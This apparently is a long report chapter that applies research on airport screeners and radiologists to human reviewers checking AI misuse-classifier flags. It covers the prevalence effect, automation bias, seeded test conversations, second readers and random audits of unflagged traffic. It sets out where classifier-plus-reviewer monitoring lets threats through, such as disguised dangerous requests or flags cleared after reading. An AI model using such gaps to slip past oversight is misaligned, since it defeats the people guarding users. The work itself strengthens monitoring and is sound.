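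*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) shows the pattern in more detail, using a later version of the task. The analysis covered 97 students, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
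| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The criterion describes how much evidence people want before they answer "threat". If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher criterion (*c*) means a stronger tendency to answer "no threat". As tools became rarer, the students' sensitivity changed little but their criterion rose steeply, so they missed five times as many tools and raised hardly any false alarms. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because half the students did the blocks with the rarest tools first, half did them last, and the order made no significant difference.

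Trained staff show the same effect. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained American airport screeners five sets of X-ray images to search for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

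The most realistic evidence comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where the prevalence was 50%.

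The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that people should try harder when they believe a real patient depends on them, which would have improved the clinic's figures. That answers the worry about motivation, but the radiologists may also have found it easier to concentrate in a session with nothing else to do. The error rates imply a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so in the clinic the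 radiologists seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as well as using a different criterion.

### Stopping too soon and asking for too much proof

A screener who passes a bag containing a knife may have looked at the knife and mistaken it for a pen, or may have stopped searching before reaching it. Wolfe and a colleague, Michael Van Wert, proposed that rarity makes both failures more common by shifting two separate thresholds, so that people need more evidence before calling an item a threat and give up searching sooner. A reviewer of chatbot conversations can fail in the same two ways, by mistaking a suspicious passage for homework or by skimming a long exchange and never reaching the passage.

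There is extensive evidence that the first threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "no threat" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Even so, the analysis predicts a shift in the same direction in nearly any new study.

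Error rates can't show whether people also stop searching too soon, because inspecting fewer objects reduces both detections and false alarms, much as a stricter criterion does. Timing and eye movements are more informative. Miyazaki's students took longer to answer "no tool" than "tool" when half the images had one, but when tools were rare, they answered "no tool" faster. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Those who spent longer on displays without the letter tended to find it more often when it was there (a correlation of 0.79).

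People don't seem to miss rare threats simply out of a habit of pressing "no". Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of an experiment in which Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, as expected if people shift their criterion for calling something a threat, but people did not answer "threat" any faster, even though they gave that answer nearly every time. Another team found that the prevalence effect vanished when people could correct their last answer, but Chen and Howe note that such corrections don't remove the effect in harder searches. An "Are you sure?" button on the review screen is therefore unlikely to help much.

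Eye-tracking studies support both causes. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) reports that when targets are rare, searchers are less likely to look at them before giving up and less likely to recognise the ones they do look at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical search at about six seconds, which leaves checkpoint screeners little time for either step.

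An AI company could find out, without eye tracking, whether its reviewers more often miss misuse because they never open the relevant passages or because they open them and still clear them. It would need some conversations with known answers and a record of which parts each reviewer opened. If reviewers aren't opening the passages, the software should take them straight to the text that triggered the classifier. If they open the passages and still clear them, they need a lower threshold for flagging misuse or better knowledge of the subject.

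### Time on task

Classic vigilance experiments used signals that lasted a second or two at most, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. Security video poses a similar problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people watching simulated footage from several cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often. A flagged conversation, like the image of a bag, stays on the screen until someone deals with it, so a brief lapse matters less, but the prevalence effect still makes people more likely to miss threats when they are rare.

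European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger examined that limit in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), a study of breaks and target prevalence in a 60-minute baggage task that Caruso and colleagues include in their analysis. Studying breaks and prevalence together can separate the effects of fatigue from those of rarity. Misses caused by fatigue should increase during the hour and fall after a break, whereas misses caused by rarity should be frequent as soon as people have learned how seldom threats appear.

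Before copying the 20-minute figure, AI companies could make the same comparison by plotting how often reviewers catch known threats against the minutes since their last break. They could then set the shift limit where the catch rate starts to fall. If it never falls, shorter shifts will only cost money. Peltier and Becker's results suggest that any gains from shorter shifts would be modest. They tested how well each student's attention held up during a 15-minute letter task. The scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with finding rare targets, so they accounted for less than a tenth of the differences between people in finding them.

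### When people start to see too many threats

Rarity can also lead people to flag too much. In 2018 Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time, such as coloured dots, more or less threatening faces, and more or less unethical scientific experiments. As clear examples became rarer, people began to include borderline items they would previously have left out. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer affected by it would start to treat ordinary virology questions as weapons research because real weapons research had stopped appearing.

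Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the contradiction to feedback. People who learn after every answer that "no threat" was correct soon come to expect no threats, while people who get no feedback and keep answering "no threat" may begin to doubt their standard and relax it. In their meta-analysis, feedback after every item increased the shift towards "no threat" by about one standard deviation. Summaries after a whole block had no measurable effect, but that result comes from only six comparisons in one publication.

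But withholding feedback doesn't reliably turn misses into false alarms. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, people without feedback did not make the usual shift towards answering "no threat", but they did not clearly widen the category either. The radiologists in the hospital study rarely got immediate feedback, and they still missed 30% of the cancers. Concept change occurs more reliably when people sort single items along a continuous scale than when they search for something hidden among other things.

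Missed threats should therefore be the main error when reviewers search long conversations for one dangerous passage and quickly learn that the accounts they cleared were harmless. Reviewers are more likely to widen the category of misuse when they judge short requests against a loosely worded definition and never learn how the cases turned out. Many review teams will do both kinds of work.

Reviewers are also likely to see plenty of evidence that they have been too strict and almost none that they have been too lenient. A gene therapist whose account they wrongly suspend will probably complain, while an attacker they wrongly clear has every reason to keep quiet. Over time, this should push reviewers towards clearing more flags, even in a company that gives no formal feedback.

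A company can check for drift in either direction by putting the same set of borderline cases into the queue every few months. If the policy has not changed but reviewers uphold cases in June that they cleared in January, their idea of a threat has widened, and the reverse means it has narrowed.

### How rare threats are in a review queue

Reviewers see only what the classifier flags, so the prevalence they face is the classifier's PPV, not the share of threats in all traffic. For Iris, the earlier estimate of 1 real flag in 640 is a prevalence of 0.16%. The psychologists who checked a mental health chatbot under the stricter flagging rule faced a prevalence of about 50%, the level at which laboratory studies find few misses. A more precise classifier gives reviewers fewer flags to read and should also make them less likely to miss the real ones.

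Few experiments have used a prevalence as low as 0.16%, because collecting even a handful of targets takes thousands of trials. A mobile phone game in which players screen bags has supplied some of the missing data. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals and their answers had no real consequences, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a review team.

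Those frequencies are for each type of item, and the players adjusted to each type separately. So if most true flags in a queue concern fraud, reviewers will stay alert to fraud but may miss the one conversation a year about a nerve agent, even if the queue's overall PPV is respectable. Separate queues for separate harms would help, provided that reviewers of the rarest harms also get practice cases. In one experiment described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), assigning different types of rare target to different searchers reduced misses.

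Some of the shift towards "no threat" is sensible. Evans and colleagues compare it to doubting that a light in the sky is a flying saucer. Let *p* be the PPV, and let *L* be how many times likelier the text of a conversation would be if it came from an attacker than if it came from a harmless user. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total harm from mistakes should uphold the flag when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of wrongly upholding / cost of wrongly clearing).

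With a PPV of 1 in 640, if missing an attacker and wrongly upholding a flag are equally bad, *L* would have to exceed 639 to justify upholding, and the reviewer would be right to clear almost everything. But if upholding only sends the case for a further check, and missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary check, *L* need only exceed 0.64, so even a conversation that looks slightly more innocent than guilty should go forward. If upholding means suspending an account, and missing an attacker is only ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension, *L* must exceed about 64. The required evidence differs so much that reviewers who apply one instinctive standard to both decisions will get at least one of them wrong.

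Incentives can make people's instincts better reflect these consequences. Hadjipanayi and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when those targets earned larger rewards, although how often targets appeared still influenced them more than the reward did. A company that grades its reviewers on speed, or on how rarely users appeal, instead rewards them for clearing flags.

### Putting known threats in the queue

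In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) reports that his laboratory tried many remedies for the prevalence effect, mainly with X-ray images of bags, and that most failed. Forcing people to slow down did not eliminate the effect. In Miyazaki's study, filming students as they searched reduced misses at 2% prevalence only from 33.4% to 30.7%.

In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people pointed to whichever item looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. But in baggage screening this would mean an alarm on every harmless bag, and when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses returned. Asking reviewers to mark the most suspicious passage before giving a verdict may therefore make them read more carefully without making them more willing to uphold the flag.

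Showing people more targets works better. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which shows screeners fake weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that screeners are told immediately when they catch a fake threat, and that those with poor monthly results must take extra training. Authorities introduced the system mainly for training and monitoring, but it also means screeners see threats more often. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues observe that without it, a screener might never see a real threat in their whole career.

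Wolfe's laboratory had its best results with short bursts of frequent targets. Only 2% of the bags people searched contained a target, but occasionally they got a block of 40 bags in which half did, with feedback after each answer. Their misses on the ordinary bags fell to the level normally seen at 50% prevalence. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from other items. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells found some gain in sensitivity too. Chen and Howe point out that the benefit wears off within a few dozen images, so one practice session at the start of a shift would help only briefly.

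Becker and colleagues scattered the practice cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers mixed 50 "probe" displays, which always contained a T and were followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary displays. This improved detection on the ordinary displays about as much as a burst of practice cases did, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

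In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this happened because students looked first at the items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, but students inspected hardly more items than before (16.8 of 24, up from 16.5).

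For AI review, the equivalent is a seeded conversation, a realistic attack that staff write and hide among the real flags. If the seeds were all crude requests for bomb recipes, reviewers would mostly learn to spot those. The seeds need to cover the disguises the company fears most, such as a dangerous question presented as vaccine research. Staff also need to replace them regularly as attackers change their methods, though seeds will help least against attacks that nobody has thought of.

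A modest increase in prevalence requires a manageable number of seeds. To raise the prevalence in a queue of *N* flags from almost nothing to *q*, a company must add *qN*/(1 − *q*) seeds. For a queue of 500 flags a day, that is about 10 seeds to reach 2%, about 56 to reach 10%, and 500 to reach 50%. In the laboratory, prevalence effects are large even at the 1% or 2% that airport screeners experience, so ten seeds a day would probably be more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

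Evans and colleagues propose that hospitals routinely use seeded cases in this way as an audit. To seed cases in their own study, they had to invent names and patient records, attach them to the images, and keep the fake cases out of the official reports. An AI company would need a similar safeguard to ensure that a seeded conversation never led to a real police report. It should also seed some harmless conversations that look suspicious, since a reviewer who upholds every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

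### A second reader

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of threats would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, and 30% if they always missed the same ones. In Wolfe's baggage experiments, pairs missed about as many targets as the better of the two searchers did alone. Kunar and colleagues later found that double reading significantly reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task, so the evidence is mixed. Two people who work through the same queue learn the same expectation from it, so there is no reason for their errors to be independent.

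In breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better used searching images known to contain a target. In one arrangement, pairs of volunteers searched the same images, 4% of which had a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, each volunteer searched half as many of these images, plus enough "catch trials" (images that always contained a target) to raise the prevalence to 44%. A pair of reviewers then checked the results.

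The catch trials made people more willing to report a target, and people found more targets. But false alarms also rose, and neither experiment gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not deserve a clinical trial, but each experiment had only seven pairs of initial searchers, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison also slightly favored the catch trials. Each person saw the same number of images under both methods, but in the first experiment people took 22.8 seconds to reject an image with catch trials and 13.5 seconds with double reading.

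An AI company's choice between seeded conversations and a second reader depends on what happens after a reviewer upholds a flag. If the next step is a quick further check, extra false alarms are tolerable and seeded conversations are the better use of staff time, because they also measure reviewers' performance. If the next step is a suspension or a call to the police, a second reader makes more sense, preferably one who sees a higher proportion of real misuse than the first, such as a senior reviewer who receives only escalated cases and disagreements.

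Reflection used three human annotators to check the labels for Iris, which is a form of double reading. But the annotators did this before release, when nobody was reviewing a live queue of flags that were almost all harmless.

Companies can also choose their reviewers more carefully. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found them all. In their own study, a few short tests accounted for more than half of the variation in how well students found a rare letter. The best single predictor was how well a student found the same letter when it was common, which takes minutes to measure. An AI company could test applicants on a set of conversations in which half are attacks and hire those who do best, but it would have to use seeded cases to confirm that higher scorers also do better in the real queue.

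### Covert tests at American airports

In 2015 undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to carry weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. Screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners still did not find the fake explosive.

Peltier and Becker cite a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners and suggest that the prevalence effect may explain it. The covert tests behind that figure cannot support this explanation. The department's inspector general told Congress that tests at eight airports had found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error, the Washington television station WJLA reported. Screeners cannot spot an object that the scanner does not register. The tests also had no comparison group of screeners who saw threats often,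 and the published result does not include a false alarm rate.

These tests are good evidence about the checkpoint as a whole. If the 70 attempts were typical, checkpoints would probably have stopped between 1% and 12% of people who set out to beat the system. That estimate doesn't cover travellers who forget they are carrying a pocketknife. When investigators repeated the exercise in 2017, mock weapons and explosives got through more than 70% of the time, according to the trade publication IFSEC Global. This looks like progress, but the department classified its recommendations, and outsiders can't tell whether the testers used equally difficult methods.

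An AI company could run the same kind of test by sending realistic attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and following each one until somebody makes a final decision. The test would show whether the classifier missed the attack, the flag sat unread in the queue, or a reviewer read the conversation and cleared it. Engineers can retrain a classifier that missed an attack, but retraining it will not help if a reviewer dismissed a correct flag.

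## Relying too much on the machine

A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag has trusted the classifier too little, but reviewers can also trust it too much and let its verdict replace their own reading of the conversation. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a threat because the machine missed it, as when a screener passes a block of explosive because no red frame appeared. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a false alarm, as when a reviewer suspends a gene therapist's account because the classifier flagged a question about viral shells.

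People who have learned to ignore a machine's false alarms can still be prone to automation bias, because the same experience can also teach them to trust the machine when it raises no alarm.

### Alarms and silence

At the checkpoint in the table of counts, only about 4% of the software's alarms are real, but 99.8% of the bags it passes (7,920 of 7,934) are free of explosives. After a year there, a screener has good reason to doubt the alarms and even better reason to trust the software when it passes a bag. That screener will dismiss many of the 86 bombs that the software flags and may not look hard for the 14 that it misses.

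Researchers therefore measure compliance with alarms separately from *reliance*, which *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of items without an alarm for which the person also answers "no threat". A single rate of agreement with the machine can hide both. At the checkpoint above, a screener who passes every bag agrees with the software 79% of the time, with 0% compliance and 100% reliance. A screener who stops 79% of the bags with alarms and passes 79% of those without has the same agreement rate, but 79% compliance and 79% reliance.

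Reliance and compliance can also change independently. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people were told that a system was right about 80% of the time, and others that it failed 20% of the time. Oddly, the positive wording made people rely on the system less, and it had no effect on their compliance.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and traced these problems to attention. People become complacent about a machine when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with checking it. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that teams are prone to it too. If they are right, telling reviewers to stay sceptical will achieve little, and a company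 has to change what reviewers see and when.

### A frame around the wrong object

An alarm can misdirect a screener's attention even when the screener rejects it. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of what they call a *miscue*, when software marks a harmless object in a bag that has a weapon somewhere else. They recruited 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99, leaving out seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data.

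Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 X-ray images. The images contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The simulated explosives detection system correctly framed 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and drew 32 wrong frames, a false alarm rate of about 7%. The screeners were in three groups, which differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun or knife | Bombs found |
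|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false alarms | 32 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues | 0 | 32 | 92% |
| Both kinds | 16 | 16 | 90% |

Both groups with miscues missed more knives than the group without them. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percent and consider it substantial for security, although the effect is statistically small. Guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape. Screeners who saw only miscues found guns about as often as screeners who saw none, but the group with both kinds of wrong frame found fewer.

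The screeners followed miscues less often than ordinary false alarms, so they were not simply believing the software. They usually saw that the framed object was harmless, but some still missed the knife. They may have stopped searching after checking the frame, or the frame may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the bag. Response times did not differ between the groups, but that doesn't settle the question, because time spent on the frame could have left less time for the rest of the bag.

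An average over all knives may understate the danger. Only 16 of the 32 knives shown to the miscue group were in bags with a frame in the wrong place. If screeners found the other 16 as well as usual, an overall gap of 8 percentage points implies a gap of about 16 points for the bags with a misplaced frame. But the group that saw both kinds of error had only eight such knives and did no better, so the same calculation would give it an implausible gap of 32 points. Chance differences between groups of about 33 people may explain part of that result. Screeners in that group may also have been less sure what a wrong frame meant, as Huegli and colleagues suggest, while those who saw only miscues could learn to look for something else when a frame was wrong.

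The results for bombs are more reassuring. The software framed 75% of them and the screeners found at least 90%, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that had no frame. They clearly did not assume that a bag without a frame was safe. Huegli and colleagues point out that nobody could become complacent about software whose frames were right only 48 times out of 80. People have less reason to check a more accurate classifier, so improving one risks making them complacent.

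Huegli and colleagues repeat the advice to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search, and want screeners to keep examining the image as well. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), which summarises the experiment for airports, recommends only clear instructions to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The experiment did not test such an instruction, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives some reason to doubt that it would be enough. Threats were far more common in the experiment (24% of images) than at a checkpoint (2% to 4%, including test images), and the researchers expect miscues to do more harm when threats are rarer.

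Students in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan did much worse than the professional airport screeners. The students searched grey X-ray images for knives and, according to Huegli and colleagues, missed most of the knives when the software marked the wrong place. The screeners had training and coloured images, and both probably helped.

Marking a suspicious area can help as well as harm. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the whole image. The circle can cause attentional tunnelling, in which people fix on the marked area and neglect the rest, but people still made better use of it than of the border. When Goh took the aid away, those who had worked with one did better than those who had never had one. This may be because they had learned to recognise the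 targets, since eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent longer looking at them.

### Hurried decisions

A long queue seems likely to make people rely more on the machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this on 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. They viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they inspected. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time showed its verdict as a red or green signal.

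People with 5 seconds per bag got 83.7% of bags right, compared with 90.4% for those with 10. Misses accounted for most of the difference. Time pressure did not make people depend more on the aid. The hurried group should have done so, because their sensitivity was 1.96, while the aid alone would have scored 2.59. The group with more time scored 2.81 and did not need it.

The aid slightly reduced overall accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. When a bag was harmless, people with the aid stopped searching sooner and uncovered less of the image. This is consistent with people starting to rely on the aid, but the experiment could hardly show any resulting harm because the aid missed only two threats per person. Earlier studies with much stricter time limits found that people followed the machine more, so the result may not hold for a reviewer with a few seconds for each conversation.

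For most review teams, the immediate danger of haste is probably that people read less and miss more. Rieger and colleagues found that hurried people also needed more evidence before they answered "threat", and the rarity of real attackers pushes reviewers in the same direction.

### Highlights, labels and summaries

Suppose a biology classifier flags the conversation about viral shells, and the review screen highlights the question that triggered the flag. The reviewer recognises the question as ordinary gene therapy research and clears the flag. Forty messages later in the conversation, the user describes a plan to hurt a former colleague. The reviewer was right about the flag but missed the threat, like the screener who correctly dismissed the frame around a laptop and overlooked the knife.

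Taking reviewers straight to the text that triggered the classifier helps if they would otherwise never find it, but the baggage experiments suggest that it also makes them less likely to notice anything else. A category label such as "biological weapons" is closer to Goh's green border. The reviewer knows what to look for but not where, so the label may narrow the search to one kind of harm without saving much reading. A model-written summary is riskier than either, because the reviewer may never open the conversation. A screener can still see the whole bag when the frame is misplaced, but a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot find a threat it leaves out.

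Direct tests on people who moderate text are scarce, and the closest evidence comes from data labelling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Letting reviewers uphold a flag with one click but making them write a paragraph to clear it makes commission errors more likely, while the reverse makes misses more likely. The two decisions should take about equal effort, unless the company has decided which error it prefers.

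Making reviewers put in some effort before they decide can help. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that alters hateful text to protect moderators' mental health, and reports that the altered text can also provide "positive friction", which makes moderators think more carefully. But software that hides or softens part of a conversation could also remove an important detail, so reviewers need a quick way to see the original.

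The evidence is mixed on whether explanations, a popular remedy for automation bias, reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check computer code, summarises earlier research on people. That research found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system's advice, but reduce this overreliance when checking the advice is much easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation is easy to check if it quotes the suspicious sentence and names the rule it breaks. If it instead gives a general account of the user's intentions, the reviewer cannot easily check it and may accept it because it reads well.

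Chavaillaz and colleagues tried explaining the machine's weaknesses instead. They told half of 120 students that the software might mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. These students took longer to answer but did not detect weapons any better. The explanation was general and gave them no way to tell which alarms were wrong.

A classifier's explanation may also come from a different part of the system than its decision. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reasons in internal numerical states, which people cannot read. Its largest version reaches a verdict in about 57 milliseconds. A separate, smaller model writes an explanation from the conversation and those internal states, but only when an auditor asks for one, which saves a great deal of computing. In the best result, another language model judged 87.73% of the explanations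 acceptable. A reviewer should treat such an explanation as a suggestion about where to look, and shouldn't clear or uphold a flag on that basis alone.

### Reading what nobody flagged

Better screens can reduce errors on flagged conversations, but they don't help with threats the classifier never flagged, because no reviewer sees those. The main remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

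In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) used a small language model to label 124,757 discussions as toxic or not toxic. The discussions came from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. A second program then looked for probable mistakes and picked out 1,874 discussions for human review. The review took about 16 hours and led to 169 corrections, 155 of them to toxic discussions that the model had labelled harmless.

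The researchers then drew a sample of 5,000 "unflagged" discussions, meaning those the second program had not picked out as possibly mislabelled. Some unflagged discussions carried a toxic label. Reviewers found 11 errors in the sample.

| Model's label | Discussions read | Errors found | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 4,800 | 4 | 0.083% | 0.023% to 0.213% |
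| Toxic | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.42% to 7.07% |

Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.90% of their final labels are correct, but toxic discussions are so rare that labelling everything "not toxic" would have been right more than 99% of the time. The four missed cases are more informative about omission errors. About 122,000 unflagged discussions were labelled "not toxic", so a miss rate of 0.083% implies that roughly 100 of them were toxic. The final dataset has 946 discussions labelled toxic, so the system missed about a tenth of all toxic discussions, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 22%.

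Even this may be too low. The reviewers judged whether the model's label was correct, which invites automation bias. Two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the first 500 discussions they both read, but that is weak evidence of accuracy if the label influenced both of them. An AI company that audits its unflagged traffic should hide the classifier's label from the people who read the sample.

Misuse is probably much rarer than rudeness among programmers, so the samples have to be much larger. If a fraction *r* of unflagged conversations are missed threats, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or approximately *e*^(−*rn*). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a company needs *rn* to be about 3, which is the rule from the mental health study turned round:

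*n* ≈ 3 / *r*.

The value of *r* depends on the classifier as well as on the traffic. With *h*, *f* and *p* as in the PPV formula,

*r* = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If Iris operates at its 5% limit and we assume a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, *r* is about 1 in 44,000. A better classifier makes *r* smaller, which makes the audit harder.

Finding one missed threat would prove that threats get through, but it would give only a very rough estimate of how many. The uncertainty in a count of *k* rare cases is about 2/√*k* of the estimate, so a company needs about 16 cases to know the rate to within 50%. The last column of the next table is based on the speed of the GitHub reviewers, who spent about 31 seconds on each of the 1,874 discussions. Long conversations about virology would take longer to review.

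| Missed threats among unflagged conversations | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample to estimate the rate to within half | Reading time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,200 (as on GitHub) | 3,600 | 19,200 | 31 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 | 256 hours |
| 1 in 44,000 (Iris, assumed prevalence) | 132,000 | 704,000 | 1,130 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 16 million | 25,600 hours |

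A large AI company could occasionally do the review in the third row. The fourth row would take about a dozen people a year and expose three million private conversations to strangers in the hope of finding one threat.

The company can find missed threats by reading fewer conversations if it samples some parts of the traffic more heavily. Suppose that half of Iris's missed threats are in the 1% of unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Missed threats there would be about 50 times as common as in unflagged conversations overall, or 1 in 880, and a sample of about 2,600 would probably include one. The company can still estimate the total number of missed threats by weighting each one it finds. If it reads one conversation in 100 from some part of the traffic, each threat found there counts as about 100. It also has to keep reading some low-scoring conversations, because an attack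 in a disguise new to the classifier may score close to zero.

Asking a second model to check the first can miss most errors, evidently because two models can make the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested this approach on 898 discussions with human labels. The second language model disagreed with the first on 87 of them, but those disagreements covered only about 5% of the first model's errors. The researchers' own program, which used scores for features such as escalating tension and subtle criticism, caught 69%. Only human reading of a random sample would have revealed the mistakes the two models shared.

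### Judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the classifier's. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *Trusting the Tool* reports that these rules reduce over-reliance in people. It also tests a version on language models, which is relevant if a company uses a model as its second reviewer.

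Baggage research gives less reason for optimism. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) reports three experiments in which people looked for knives with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The experiments varied when the aid's verdict appeared relative to the image, how common knives were, and how certain people could be about the target. Performance was similarly poor throughout. It came closest to the prediction of a model in which people defer to the aid at random half the time. Under that model, someone who would catch 60% of threats alone and has an aid that catches 80% would catch 70%, fewer than the aid would catch by itself.

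People who decide before seeing the classifier's verdict may therefore follow fewer wrong verdicts, but they may still hold on to a wrong "no threat" when the classifier is right. The second mistake is more worrying in a queue where reviewers already tend to clear too much.

It is also hard in practice to hide the classifier's verdict, because reviewers know that every conversation in their queue was flagged. The company can hide the category, the score and the highlighted passage until the reviewer has answered, which should at least help with the threat forty messages later. To hide the flag itself, it has to mix in unflagged conversations, which makes real threats rarer. If 10 of 500 flags are real, adding 500 unflagged conversations cuts their share from 2% to about 1%, and reviewers will probably miss more of them. Separate audit sessions would avoid this problem in the daily queue,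 and they could use the random sample that the company needs anyway.

A company could test the proposal by giving its own reviewers planted conversations, some of them attacks and some harmless look-alikes. It would record each reviewer's answer before and after showing the classifier's verdict, then count how many answers the verdict corrected and how many it made wrong. It should count attacks and harmless conversations separately, because clearing ten biology students whom reviewers had wrongly flagged does not make up for letting go one attacker whom a reviewer had caught.

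## Clearing an alarm by a second look or by a further search

A reviewer who rereads a flagged conversation has the same evidence as the classifier. Rereading can still justify an override, because a person may understand the words better than the software. A reviewer can also look for new evidence, such as whether the user works at a laboratory that studies viral shells. The equivalent choice at an airport is between a second look at the image and a secondary search. The baggage research gives good reason to distrust a clearance based only on a second look, at least when the threat is hard to recognise and missing it would be disastrous.

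### Bombs built into laptops

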